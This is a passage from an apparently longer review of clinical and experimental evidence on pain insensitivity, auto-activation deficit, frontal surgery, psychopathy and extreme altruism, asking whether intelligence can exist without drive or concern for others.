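In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including most of the amygdala on each side. Molaison, known for most of his life as H.M., could no longer form lasting memories of events. But his IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 two years after it.

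In 1985 Nancy Hebben, Suzanne Corkin and colleagues reported that H.M. also had trouble judging the state of his own body. They applied heat of varying intensity to his skin. He was worse than healthy people and other amnesic patients at telling the intensities apart, and he called none of them painful. When they asked him to rate his hunger before and after meals, his answers hardly changed. One evening the staff gave him a second full dinner about a minute after he finished the first, and he ate nearly all of it.

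H.M. may have eaten the second dinner because he had forgotten the first, but a full stomach should still have put him off. Memory loss also poorly explains the pain results, since the other amnesic patients did not respond as he did. The researchers suspected that the damage to his amygdala was the cause. Even if they were right, he may have felt pain and hunger but been unable to judge or describe them.

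His case is weaker evidence than Cameron's about life without distress, because the operation took away several things at once and he depended on other people for the rest of his life. But although his reports of hunger and pain were blunted, he was not generally inert. He liked crosswords and worked willingly with researchers for decades.

### Auto-activation deficit

The French neurologist Michel Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes a much more disabling kind of calm. (He is not the Habib who led the study of Cameron.) One of his patients was a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning and loved gardening, reading and good food. Then small strokes damaged the caudate nucleus on both sides of his brain. The caudate nucleus is part of the *basal ganglia*, a group of structures deep in the brain that help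 select and start actions.

Within weeks the professor had lost interest in almost everything. "I just lack spirit, energy," he said. "I have no go." He had no appetite and ate only on principle. He could still do some of his teaching as a matter of routine. In seven years of appointments he never began a conversation with his neurologist. He sat still and silent until the neurologist asked him something, then gave a short, sensible answer. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking of nothing at all.

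Habib and his colleague Michel Poncet published this case in 1988 with that of a 64-year-old retired police officer who had similar strokes. He made no plans and showed no concern for his own health or his family. He didn't ask for food even after more than 24 hours without it, and ate dishes he used to dislike as contentedly as his old favourites. He too said he had no thoughts when left alone.

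Dominique Laplane's group in Paris had begun to describe the condition, now usually called auto-activation deficit, a few years earlier. Their first patient became ill after a wasp sting and their second after carbon monoxide poisoning, and both seemed to have damage to the globus pallidus, another part of the basal ganglia. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) reported three patients with normal intellectual abilities and few or no problems with movement. Their inertia lifted when someone else stimulated them. Some patients with the condition also develop pointless rituals. One of the early Paris patients had to keep counting until he reached a multiple of nine.

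Ali-Chérif and colleagues in Marseille described a 19-year-old woman in a Corsican village. One morning her parents left her on a bench in the square for a short rest before she went home. After sunset they found her in exactly the same place. On another day she lay under an umbrella on the beach and was badly sunburnt because she did not move when the shade did.

Doctors can mistake this condition for depression, since people with either may sit at home and do very little. But depressed people typically feel sad and dwell on painful thoughts, while these patients report no sadness and very little thought of any kind.

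### What the patients can do when someone asks

The professor scored highly on tests of general ability, and his memory was intact. The police officer's results were also mostly normal. The exceptions were tests of executive functions, such as planning and switching between rules. In one of these, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to work out the rule for sorting cards from the examiner's replies of "right" or "wrong". The professor had not found the first rule after 50 attempts.

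This failure is important because the test requires more initiative from the patient than most test questions do. He has to come up with possible rules and try them out, and the professor had stopped coming up with things unprompted. His low score may therefore reflect the same loss of drive as his silence in the consulting room, or the strokes may have damaged his reasoning and drive separately.

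Evidence from patients who partly recovered suggests that drive and reasoning can fail separately. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes LD, a 26-year-old kitchen assistant whose heart stopped after a heroin overdose. After a 15-day coma, he spoke and acted only when prompted, and he said his mind was completely empty. Three years later, he was choosing films to watch and going shopping, and he had started to dream again. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75%, but his memory and executive functions had hardly improved.

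A travelling salesman in Michel Habib's review recovered in the opposite way from LD. Two small strokes in the thalamus, which relays signals between the basal ganglia and the cortex, left him passive and indifferent and impaired his memory and abstract reasoning. Over the next year his memory and reasoning gradually recovered, but his drive did not. Together the two men come close to a double dissociation, though not a clean one, because their injuries were in different places and LD's damage was widespread.

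LD's results also show that "normal intelligence" is too broad a description of these patients as a group. He scored 99 and later 92 on a test of reasoning with patterns, where the average is 100, but only 79 and then 84 on a verbal scale. He had left school after eight years and had no test scores from before the overdose, so it is hard to tell how much verbal ability he had lost. The professor is a better example of high ability without drive.

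### Squeezing for money

These case histories suggest that the patients respond to other people's instructions but not to their own wants. Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, tested this idea by having people squeeze a handgrip under two conditions. In one, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, people chose how hard to squeeze, and a harder squeeze won them a larger share of a sum that varied between trials. The researchers also measured sweating as a sign of how strongly people reacted to the money.

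One study compared 13 people with auto-activation deficit, 13 with Parkinson's disease who were off their medication, and a healthy group. The people with auto-activation deficit could follow instructions to squeeze more or less hard. But when they played for money, a larger sum did little to make them squeeze harder. Their skin still reacted to the larger sum, so they seem to have registered that more money was at stake.

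In healthy people this step is largely automatic. *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues, 2007) found that healthy volunteers squeezed harder for larger amounts of money even when they could not say how much was at stake. A region at the base of the forebrain, near the structures damaged in auto-activation deficit, was involved. If effort normally follows value without a conscious decision, people who have lost that link may not try harder just because they know one prize is bigger than another. EVR had a similar problem in that he could list his options but not act sensibly on them, though he did not lack projects.

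The patients might also hold back because effort feels unusually unpleasant to them. Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone-induced Parkinsonism*, tested this in people whose use of the drug methcathinone had damaged the globus pallidus and a neighbouring region. When deciding whether a reward was worth the work, these people gave less weight than usual to the size of the reward but normal weight to the effort. They had a different illness from the patients in the grip experiment, but their choices suggest that a person can become less responsive to rewards without finding effort more unpleasant.

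*Dopamine*, a chemical messenger in the basal ganglia, helps turn expected rewards into action, so doctors have tried to restore drive with drugs that boost dopamine, with mixed results. LD took up to 750 mg a day of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, with no visible benefit. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) reports more success with a man who had become profoundly apathetic after damage to both sides of the globus pallidus. In games where he earned rewards with quick eye movements, the size of the reward made little difference to him. Levodopa partly restored his response to rewards, and a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors worked better. He also became more motivated and sociable.

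Low dopamine probably does not fully explain auto-activation deficit. In the grip experiment, the people with Parkinson's disease had low dopamine but still squeezed harder for larger sums. Whether a drug helps may depend on how much of the pathway from reward to action has survived, but two treated patients are too few to tell.

### Frontal surgery

From the late 1930s to the 1950s, surgeons cut into the frontal lobes of tens of thousands of psychiatric patients, mostly to relieve severe distress. Many patients became calmer but also lost initiative. In the late 1940s, researchers on the Columbia-Greystone project at a New Jersey hospital tested patients before and after removing parts of the frontal cortex and found no lasting fall in IQ. Findings like this persuaded many people that the frontal lobes had little to do with intelligence.

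That conclusion went too far. Patients may have scored badly before surgery because they were ill or frightened, and practice may have raised their scores afterwards, so their IQ scores could stay the same despite a real loss. Operations varied widely, and the surgeons often judged the results themselves. Some later studies found lower IQ scores. Scores on maze tests, which require planning, often fell even when IQ did not.

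It is also hard to tell how much of the lost initiative came from the surgery. Michel Habib makes this point about a related operation on the cingulate cortex, which surgeons performed to relieve severe anxiety or pain. Patients often had less drive and a poorer emotional life afterwards, but many had already been psychiatrically ill, and long hospital stays may also have made them passive.

### Distress without drive, and drive without distress

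Cameron has very little distress and has led an active life. Her case is evidence against the idea, suggested by frontal surgery, that relieving someone's distress also takes away their drive. Depression is evidence that distress isn't enough to produce drive. In *Why Don't You Try Harder?*, another handgrip experiment, people with major depression squeezed harder when their emotions were aroused, whether pleasantly or unpleasantly. But the chance of winning more money did not make them squeeze harder, although they felt that they had tried harder for it.

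Cameron and the young woman from Corsica both suffered burns that most people would have avoided. Cameron was burnt because she did not feel the heat, whereas the young woman may well have felt it but did not move. A warning would have been enough to protect Cameron, because she could have decided for herself what to do, but the young woman needed someone to tell her to move.

Cameron's case shows that a person can have goals and pursue them without much pain, fear or sadness. It doesn't show that a person can do without feelings altogether, because she is cheerful and sociable, and enjoying things or caring about people can motivate someone as well as worry can.

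The police officer with auto-activation deficit is not a clear example of intelligence without self-interest, because he lost interest in his family as well as himself. He did not even ask for food. His case shows that much of what IQ tests measure can survive when almost all motivation has gone, and in this respect he can be compared with AI systems that act only when prompted. Like EVR's case, it does not show that such a mind could develop in the first place, and a child who never started anything might not learn to talk.

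The professor still counts as intelligent by Fornasiere and colleagues' definition. Whether he counts by Bostrom's is less clear, because the professor could find ways to achieve a goal mainly when someone else set it. He had few goals of his own, though he still got up in the morning and did some of his teaching because he thought he ought to.

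## Psychopathy: people who understand others without caring about them

Unlike the professor with auto-activation deficit, who wanted almost nothing, people with psychopathy usually want plenty for themselves. They are known for having little concern for anyone else, and writers often cite them to argue that an intelligent being need not be kind. This argument assumes that they understand other people well and don't care about them. Researchers have tested both assumptions on thousands of prisoners, and both are less certain than they sound.

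### From Cleckley to Hare's checklist

Doctors have long described people who reason clearly but seem to have no conscience. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, cites the American physician Benjamin Rush, who wrote in 1786 about Servin, a prodigy in science and art with no understanding of laws or moral norms. The modern picture of psychopathy comes mainly from the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who first published *The Mask of Sanity* in 1941. Later editions list 16 features of the psychopath, beginning with superficial charm and good "intelligence". Cleckley wrote that one patient seemed colour-blind to human values "despite his sharp intelligence".

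This remark helped create the popular image of the brilliant psychopath, but it describes the patients one psychiatrist happened to see, some of whom had families who kept them out of serious trouble. People with high psychopathy scores are no cleverer on average than other people. Cleckley also wrote that his colour-blind patient couldn't see that others were moved, which is a failure of cognitive empathy by the definitions used here.

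The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare turned Cleckley's description into the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which most researchers now use. He left intelligence off the checklist. An assessor interviews the person, reads their records, and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 40. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* gives 25 or 30 as the usual threshold for psychopathy. Eighteen of the items fall into two broad factors, each with two parts.

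| Factor | Part | Examples of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpersonal | Glib charm, grandiosity, lying, conning |
| 1 | Affective | Lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness or lack of empathy |
| 2 | Lifestyle | Impulsivity, irresponsibility, no realistic long-term goals |
| 2 | Antisocial | Early behaviour problems, poor self-control, many kinds of crime |

The remaining two items are about promiscuity and short marriages.

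Because the score is a total, two people with the same diagnosis can be very different. The four affective items are together worth 8 points, so a man could in principle score zero on all of them and still reach 32, which is above the stricter threshold. That is probably rare, but it means that people with high scores don't necessarily lack empathy. Some researchers want to drop the items about crime, because they see crime as a result of the personality rather than part of it.

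The two factors seem to be linked to different weaknesses. Among 804 imprisoned men, those with higher Factor 1 scores reported less concern for others, while those with higher Factor 2 scores reported being less inclined to see things from another person's point of view. So the popular description may best fit people who score high on Factor 1 alone, but most experiments group people by total score.

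### Responses to other people's distress

In 1997 R. J. R. Blair and colleagues showed slides to 18 prisoners with psychopathy and 18 without, and measured how much they sweated. The slides showed crying faces, threats such as a coiled snake or a shark's mouth, and ordinary objects such as books. As Sackris recounts, the men with psychopathy reacted less than the others to the crying faces but about as much to the threats and ordinary objects. This suggests that they were not generally unresponsive.

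However, sweating does not show which emotion a person feels. A man might sweat at the sight of a crying face because he pities the person or because the picture makes him uneasy. Blair's result may therefore mean that men with psychopathy feel less personal distress, rather than less concern for others.

Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) asked whether men with psychopathy *cannot* respond to others or just don't do so spontaneously. They scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men in an experiment with three parts (University of Groningen, *People with psychopathy can empathize with others*, 2013). The men first watched films of two people touching hands in a loving, dismissive, painful or neutral way. They then watched the films again, and this time the researchers asked them to empathise with the people. Finally, a researcher touched the men's own hands in similar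 ways to find out which parts of their brains were active when they felt the touch themselves.

On the first viewing, these areas were less active in the offenders than in the other men. On the second, the difference was much smaller. Meffert and colleagues concluded that the offenders could respond to other people's feelings but did so less automatically. They may resemble the patients with auto-activation deficit, who could think and act when asked, except that the offenders needed a prompt only for responding to other people's feelings.

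*Reduced Multivoxel Pattern Similarity of Vicarious Neural Pain Responses in Psychopathy* found something similar in 21 people from the general community. Each felt painful pressure and watched a stranger receive it on live video. Most people's brain activity is partly alike in the two situations. It was less alike in participants with more psychopathic traits, but not after the researchers prompted them to empathise.

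A much larger experiment had a less hopeful result. Decety, Chen and colleagues scanned 121 prisoners for *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013), 37 of whom scored 30 or more on Hare's checklist. The men looked at pictures of painful injuries and imagined them happening either to themselves or to someone else. The high scorers showed the usual pattern of activity when they imagined themselves being hurt, but not when they imagined someone else. When imagining someone else, men with higher Factor 1 scores responded less in the amygdala and in the insula, a region that is also active when people are in pain themselves.

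The instructions may explain the difference. Meffert and colleagues asked the men to feel with the people in the films, while Decety and colleagues asked them to imagine an event. A person can vividly imagine a stranger's injury without sharing any of the pain. But Meffert's groups were so small that a real difference between them on the second viewing could have gone undetected, so it is too early to conclude that people with psychopathy empathize normally when asked to.

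Researchers also disagree about which ability these scans measure. The Groningen team interprets the brain activity as a sign of shared feeling. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* interprets the same result as evidence that the men were working out what others feel, but calls this reading somewhat speculative because it relies on brain activity alone. Neither reading shows that any of the men wanted the person in the film to be all right.

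### Seeing what someone else sees

Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, looked for a similar gap in cognitive empathy. They showed 106 male prisoners pictures of a figure standing in a room with dots on the walls. Sometimes a few dots were behind the figure, so it "saw" fewer than the prisoner did. The prisoner had to report, as quickly as possible, either how many dots the figure could see or how many he himself could see.

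Most people are slower when the two numbers differ. Their own view interferes when they report the figure's, and the figure's view interferes when they report their own, even though they have no reason to consider it. Prisoners with higher psychopathy scores could report the figure's view when asked, and their own view slowed them down as much as it did other prisoners. But the figure's view interfered less when they reported their own view. The men with the least interference from the figure's view also tended to have more assault charges.

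Drayton and colleagues concluded that people with psychopathy can take another person's perspective deliberately but don't do it automatically. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* (Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos, 2018), which shares an author, Laurie Santos, with that study, raises a doubt about this conclusion. It found that ordinary people showed just as much interference when there was no other person's perspective to take. The effect may come from anything that draws the eye to part of a scene, in which case the prisoners may simply have been better at ignoring what was irrelevant to their task.

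### Autism and the reverse profile

Researchers have often proposed that autism is the reverse of psychopathy, which would make the two a double dissociation. In 2010, Alice Jones and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons, with 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Some had psychopathic tendencies, some were autistic, some had conduct problems without psychopathic tendencies, and the rest were a comparison group.

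The boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less fear and less empathy for victims of aggression than the comparison boys did, but were not significantly worse at working out what other people thought. The autistic boys had trouble with this, but reported as much empathy for victims as the comparison boys did. Boys who had only conduct problems did not differ from the comparison group, so bad behaviour alone doesn't explain the result. However, the boys reported their own feelings, and a boy who wants to seem tough may say he doesn't care about a victim when he does.

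Other studies had found weaker emotional responses to others in autistic people, which would undermine the contrast with psychopathy. Much of this difference seems to be due to *alexithymia*, difficulty recognising and describing one's own feelings. About half of autistic people have it, compared with around 5% of non-autistic people. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and colleagues scanned 18 autistic adults and 18 non-autistic adults while someone close to them received painful shocks. In both groups, people with more alexithymia had a weaker response in the insula. Once the researchers accounted for alexithymia, the two groups' responses did not differ.

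This correction strengthens the contrast for autism but complicates it for psychopathy. Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, combined the results of 72 articles and found that people with more psychopathic traits also tend to have more alexithymia. Some of their apparent indifference to others may come from a general difficulty with feelings, including their own.

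Psychopathy and autism are not opposites in the brain either. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* compared 19 offenders with psychopathic traits, 20 autistic men and a comparison group of 19 as they saw and heard people express emotions. Brain areas involved in movement and touch were less active in both the offenders and the autistic men than in the comparison group. The reduction was slight in the autistic men and occurred mainly with laughter and disgust. In the offenders it was stronger and occurred with every expression except crying, where Blair's work would lead us to expect a reduction.

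Jones's study bears on the developmental question because the boys were still growing up. *The anatomy of empathy*, a review, reports that children with psychopathic traits have much the same emotional and behavioural problems as adults with those traits. Twin studies also suggest that genes considerably influence callousness by the age of seven. So some children probably have unusually little concern for other people from early on, while they are still learning to reason and to predict what others will do. They differ in this from EVR, who became indifferent after a tumour in middle age. But these children may still have had some concern for others, and they grew up among people who did.

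### How well they read other people

*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits do somewhat worse at working out what others believe, intend or feel. When a study finds that psychopathic people are "not significantly worse" at this, later accounts often call the ability "intact", which larger collections of data don't support.

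In *The relationship between trait psychopathy and emotional intelligence*, Megías, Gómez-Leal and colleagues reached a similar result with tests of *emotional intelligence*, the ability to perceive, use, understand and manage emotions. They included only studies that used tests with right and wrong answers, because people are poor judges of their own abilities. Across 13 studies and 2,401 participants, the correlation between emotional intelligence and psychopathic traits was −0.21. In about 57 of 100 random pairs of people, the person with more psychopathic traits would have lower emotional intelligence, compared with 50 if there were no relationship.

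Most of these participants were healthy people with no diagnosis. When Megías and colleagues left out the four studies that used Hare's checklist, the standard measure of psychopathy, the correlation strengthened to −0.28, so the link seems weaker in the studies that used it. One study found the link in women but not in men. Test-takers must also judge which actions would best manage a feeling or keep a relationship going, and their answers are scored against those of experts or the general public. Someone with unusual values could lose points without being bad at reading people.

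The deficit is small enough that many people with strong psychopathic traits must read others as well as the average person does. Skill at manipulation is still weak evidence of a full understanding of other people, because a swindler has to know what his victim hopes to hear but can deceive her without noticing that she is lonely or ashamed.

### Learning from punishment

People with psychopathy also have trouble learning from outcomes that are bad for themselves, which a lack of concern for others would not explain. In experiments in the 1960s, Hare showed a series of numbers to prisoners who knew they would get an electric shock at the number 8. As the 8 approached, the prisoners with psychopathy sweated less than the others.

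In 1987, Joseph Newman and colleagues had prisoners play a card game that shows how this might affect behaviour. Each card won or lost a little money, and the player could stop whenever he liked. Nine of the first ten cards were winners, eight of the next ten, and so on until every card lost. Prisoners with psychopathy kept playing for much longer than the others and lost more. But when the game made them wait five seconds after each card, with their results in front of them, they stopped about as early as everyone else. The patients with ventromedial damage similarly stuck with decks that had paid well at first on the Iowa Gambling Task.

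Newman thinks the underlying difference is in attention. He argues that once people with psychopathy are pursuing a goal, they take in little that is not part of it. In 2010 he and his colleagues showed 125 prisoners coloured letters and warned them that a shock might follow the red ones. When the task was to report the colour, a burst of noise during the red letters startled prisoners with psychopathy as much as other prisoners, a sign of normal fear. The noise startled them less when the task concerned something else about the letters and the colour was a distraction.

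If Newman is right, the same narrow attention could make a man miss both a threat to himself and someone else's expression. Psychopathy would then be a broad difference in attention and learning, with a lack of concern as one of its effects. That would fit Meffert's result, since asking the offenders to empathise made other people's feelings part of their task. It fits Blair's result less well, because the men with psychopathy responded less to the crying faces even though the faces were the only thing on the screen.

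People with psychopathy are poor examples of cold, efficient self-interest. Hare describes a man who realized on his way to a party that he had forgotten his wallet, and beat a shopkeeper rather than pay for his beer. The man wanted something for himself and had no regard for the shopkeeper, but risking prison for beer did not serve his own interests.

### The sceptics' case

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues argue that the lack of empathy in psychopathy may be mostly a myth. Their review, which Palo Alto University summarises, covered 66 studies that tested empathy or the recognition of emotions in 5,711 people assessed for psychopathy with Hare's checklists. Only 11% of the 1,672 results were statistically significant. Small studies found significant results more often than large ones did, which suggests that some of those results were flukes, since a real effect is normally easier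 to detect in a large study.

Counting results this way is crude, because a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that there is no effect, and a study with dozens of results counts for more than a careful study with two. But the average study had about 87 participants, and if psychopathy had a correlation of −0.2 with every measure of empathy, studies of that size would get a significant result nearly half the time. Only 11% of the results were significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Any deficit must therefore be small or limited to some of the measures.

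By contrast, Burghart and Mier found a correlation of −0.31 between psychopathy and empathy across 72 articles. They used a questionnaire on which people rate their own empathy, and many studies of psychopathy also rely on self-ratings. Someone who describes himself as cold on one questionnaire will probably do so on another, so we should expect a correlation.

Prisoners have reasons to overstate their empathy. When researchers asked 81 male detainees to fill in empathy questionnaires while trying to make a good impression, the men easily produced high scores. *Emotional Empathy and Psychopathy in Offenders* (Domes, Hollerbach and colleagues, 2013) compared 90 offenders with low, medium or high psychopathy scores. Those with high scores reported as much concern for others as the rest. They may have been lying, unaware of what they lacked, or right about themselves.

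Evidence from the brain is also inconsistent. Sackris describes two combined analyses of imaging studies, with 16 publications included in both. One found reduced amygdala activity in psychopathy and the other did not. *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy* found that psychopathy made no difference to the women's accuracy in judging social scenes or to their amygdala responses. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on the region that includes the area EVR lost, and most of the results showed no relationship between that region and psychopathy. Three of its five authors, including Larsen, also worked on the review of empathy, so the two reviews are not entirely independent.

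The evidence that people with psychopathy cannot tell right from wrong is weaker still. In 1995 Blair reported that they failed to distinguish moral rules, such as the rule against hitting people, from conventions, such as raising your hand in class. Most people think hitting would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it. Blair's participants treated the conventions as moral rules too, perhaps because they wanted to look reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told 109 offenders in advance that half of the examples were moral and half conventional, so calling everything morally wrong would gain them nothing. Offenders with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the others.

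Sackris also argues more generally that people have no separate faculty for moral judgement, only a general ability to judge, which they apply to many subjects, and that an injury or disorder therefore can't disable moral judgement alone. This doesn't quite follow, because a general ability can still go wrong in one area if it lacks the information it needs there. A person with good judgement might choose clashing clothes because he is colour-blind.

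The sceptics mostly dispute what the diagnosis shows, not that some people do terrible things to others and feel no remorse. Even if the groups differ little or not at all on average, a few people in each could have almost no concern for anyone. One such person of normal intelligence would be enough to show that intelligence can exist with almost no concern for others, but a high score on Hare's checklist is not enough to identify that person.

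### "Successful" psychopaths

Most of this research was done in prisons, so it may have missed the people who are best at getting what they want. *Psychopathic Personality* notes that popular portrayals range from impulsive, violent criminals to corporate figures who scheme their way to the top. Such executives would be better examples than prisoners of high practical intelligence without concern for others, if researchers could find enough of them.

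In the best-known study, Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Hare assessed 203 managers and professionals in 2010. Eight of them, or about 4%, scored 30 or more on Hare's checklist, compared with about 1% of the general population by the usual estimate. Their companies had chosen all 203 for management training, so they weren't a random sample of managers, and eight people are too few to estimate the rate in business generally. Colleagues rated those with more psychopathic traits as more charismatic and better at strategic thinking, but worse at managing, working in a team and getting things done. A later analysis of 92 samples found that people with more psychopathic traits were very slightly more likely to become leaders and very slightly less effective in that role.

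Other researchers define success as not getting caught. In 2001 Sharon Ishikawa and colleagues recruited men through temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles and found 13 with strong psychopathic traits and no criminal convictions. These men did better on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, on which the professor had done poorly, than either convicted men with similar traits or a comparison group. The researchers also asked the men in all three groups to prepare and give a speech about their own faults. The convicted men's heart rates rose less than the comparison group's, while the unconvicted men's rose more. The men who most resembled Cleckley's clever psychopath thus had stronger bodily reactions to stress than ordinary people, at least when their own reputation was threatened.

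## Unusually selfless and unusually sociable people

Some people care far more about strangers than most people do. After studying people with psychopathic traits, Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, looked for their opposites and chose people who had donated a kidney to a stranger. These donors go through extensive medical tests, surgery and a painful recovery, with a small risk of death. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a paper on children who become vegetarian, reports about 4,000 such donations in the United States and more than 1,000 in the UK between 2001 and 2022.

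People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are also unusually warm towards strangers, but most have an intellectual disability. They may show whether a strong drive for company depends on intelligence, while the donors may show whether a person can be intelligent without being self-interested.

### Kidney donors' brains

In 2014 Marsh and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 kidney donors and 20 comparison people. Georgetown University's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* reports that the donors had a larger right amygdala. According to the review *Psychopathy to Altruism*, the difference remained after adjusting for total brain size. The donors' right amygdala also responded more strongly to pictures of frightened faces, and people with a stronger response were better at recognising fear.

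Marsh sees this as the reverse of psychopathy, in which some studies have found a smaller and less responsive amygdala. But the evidence on psychopathy is inconsistent, and 19 donors is a small sample. Recognising fear is also a form of cognitive empathy, so it isn't evidence of concern for others.

Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz, Marsh and colleagues came closer to measuring affective empathy in *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* (2018). Their 25 donors and 27 comparison people each met a stranger briefly, then lay in a scanner and watched live video of a device pressing painfully on the stranger's thumbnail. Later the device pressed on their own. A sound warned them when pain was coming, so the researchers could study fear as well as pain. In the front of the insula, the donors' responses to the stranger's pain and fear overlapped more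 with their responses to their own than the comparison group's did.

Activity in the same region could still follow two different patterns. In *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2019) therefore trained a computer program to detect from a person's brain activity whether that person was in pain. They then tested whether the program could detect from the same person's brain activity when the stranger was in pain. It did this better for donors than for the comparison group, and the same was true of fear.

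The researchers also had the participants watch the stranger again after asking them to imagine how she felt. The two groups no longer differed in their response to her pain, so the main difference may be that donors imagine a stranger's feelings without being asked. The donors still showed the closer match for fear.

None of this shows that the donors wanted the stranger to feel better, because their response could have been personal distress rather than concern. They also rated her pain about the same as the comparison group did.

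### Six kinds of altruist

Kidney donors might be unusual in ways that have nothing to do with altruism, such as being comfortable in hospitals. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) looked for traits that different kinds of altruist share, using questionnaires given to 347 altruists and 207 other people. The altruists included 132 who had given a kidney to a stranger and 68 who had given one to a particular person. The rest were liver donors, bone marrow donors, aid workers, and 27 people with medals for risking their lives in a rescue.

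The altruists differed most consistently from the comparison group in *honesty-humility*, which includes an unwillingness to gain at other people's expense. Five of the six groups scored higher on it, all except the liver donors, of whom there were only 12. Four groups also reported less personal distress in emergencies, which fits the idea that they respond to a crisis by helping instead of leaving. As a whole, the altruists did not report unusual concern for others, and they were not especially bold or indifferent to risk.

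The altruists didn't report more concern for others than other people did, which counts against the view that empathy explains their behaviour. But the questionnaires may have missed a real difference, because modest people probably don't rate themselves as exceptionally caring. In interviews, altruists usually say that they are nothing special and did what anyone would have done in their place.

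Rhoads and colleagues tested altruists after their good deeds, which might have changed how they saw themselves. To check whether the altruists were merely living up to a stereotype, the researchers asked two groups of about 200 Americans what such people are like. Respondents expected altruists to be more outgoing, agreeable, conscientious and open-minded, as well as more honest and humble. They were right only about honesty and humility. This makes it less likely that the altruists were living up to a stereotype, although giving away a kidney could still change a person in unexpected ways.

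### Social discounting

Most people will give up more for a friend than for a stranger. Psychologists call this decline in generosity *social discounting*, and they measure it with choices about money. Participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from their best friend or nearest relative at number 1 to someone they barely recognise at number 100. They might then choose between keeping $125 and keeping $75 while giving another $75 to person 20. Sharing would cost them $50. Researchers vary the first amount to find the most each participant would give up for that person.

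*Social Discounting*, the paper that introduced the method, found that this amount falls along a curve called a hyperbola:

v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

Here v is the amount you would give up and N is the person's place on the list. V₀ is the amount you would give up for someone at distance zero, and k sets how steeply your generosity falls as N grows. A person with a k of zero would give up the same amount for everyone.

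In 2017 Kruti Vekaria, Marsh and colleagues gave this task to 21 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger and 39 comparison people. Georgetown University (2017) reports that the donors would give up as much for person 100 as the others would for person 20. If both groups have the same V₀, the donors' k must be a fifth of the others', since 100 times the donors' k then equals 20 times the others'. The table illustrates this with round numbers, setting V₀ at $85 and k at 0.05 for the typical person and 0.01 for the donor.

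| Place on the list (N) | Typical person gives up | Donor gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80.95 | $84.16 |
| 5 | $68.00 | $80.95 |
| 20 | $42.50 | $70.83 |
| 100 | $14.17 | $42.50 |

For person 20, the typical person's sum is 85 / (1 + 0.05 × 20), or $42.50. The donor's sum doesn't fall to that level until person 100, where it is 85 / (1 + 0.01 × 100). The two people's sums are almost the same for their closest friend but differ more for people further down the list.

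Rhoads and colleagues later found a similar difference. The k for people who had donated to strangers was about a quarter of the comparison group's. Aid workers and the other organ donors also discounted less than the comparison group. The differences for rescuers and marrow donors were in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

To test whether the donors are generous because strangers feel closer to them, Vekaria and colleagues asked people to place figures on a screen to show how close they felt to relatives, friends, neighbours and others. The donors placed them at much the same distances as everyone else. In a commentary on the study, Kalenscher (2017) concludes that donors see strangers as strangers but put a higher value on their welfare. He also warns that the money was imaginary and that the donors presumably knew why researchers were interested in them, so they may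 have given the answers they thought fitted.

### Whether donors care less about themselves

The discounting task cannot show whether donors care more about others or less about themselves, because each choice weighs one against the other. Suppose a dollar for person 100 is worth half as much to you as a dollar for yourself. You would give up as much as $37.50 so that this person could have $75. That limit would rise to $75 if you came to care either twice as much about person 100 or half as much about your own money.

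A task in which donors can't keep any of the money can help separate the two explanations. In *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, 59 donors and 71 comparison people divided real money between closer and more distant people they knew. The donors split it more evenly, and indifference to their own money can't explain this difference. The people closest to the donors did not report worse relationships, so the donors' concern for strangers does not seem to harm their close relationships.

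Donors also seem to care about themselves in ordinary ways. In the thumbnail experiment, they rated their own pain and fear about the same as the comparison group did, although the researchers had to press harder to cause them that much pain (an average of 40 pounds per square inch, compared with 26). If donors are less sensitive to pain, an operation may put them off less than it would other people, but that wouldn't explain why they want to give a kidney.

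Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, compared 61 donors with 58 similar people and found no difference in their basic values, a category that usually includes pleasure, achievement and security. The donors cared more about preventing harm and were readier to agree that everyone's welfare counts equally, but they were no more willing to harm one person to help others. Georgetown University reports that in another experiment by Marsh's group, where people could give up money to punish unfair treatment, donors punished as often as everyone else, so they don't seem unusually willing to let others take advantage of them.

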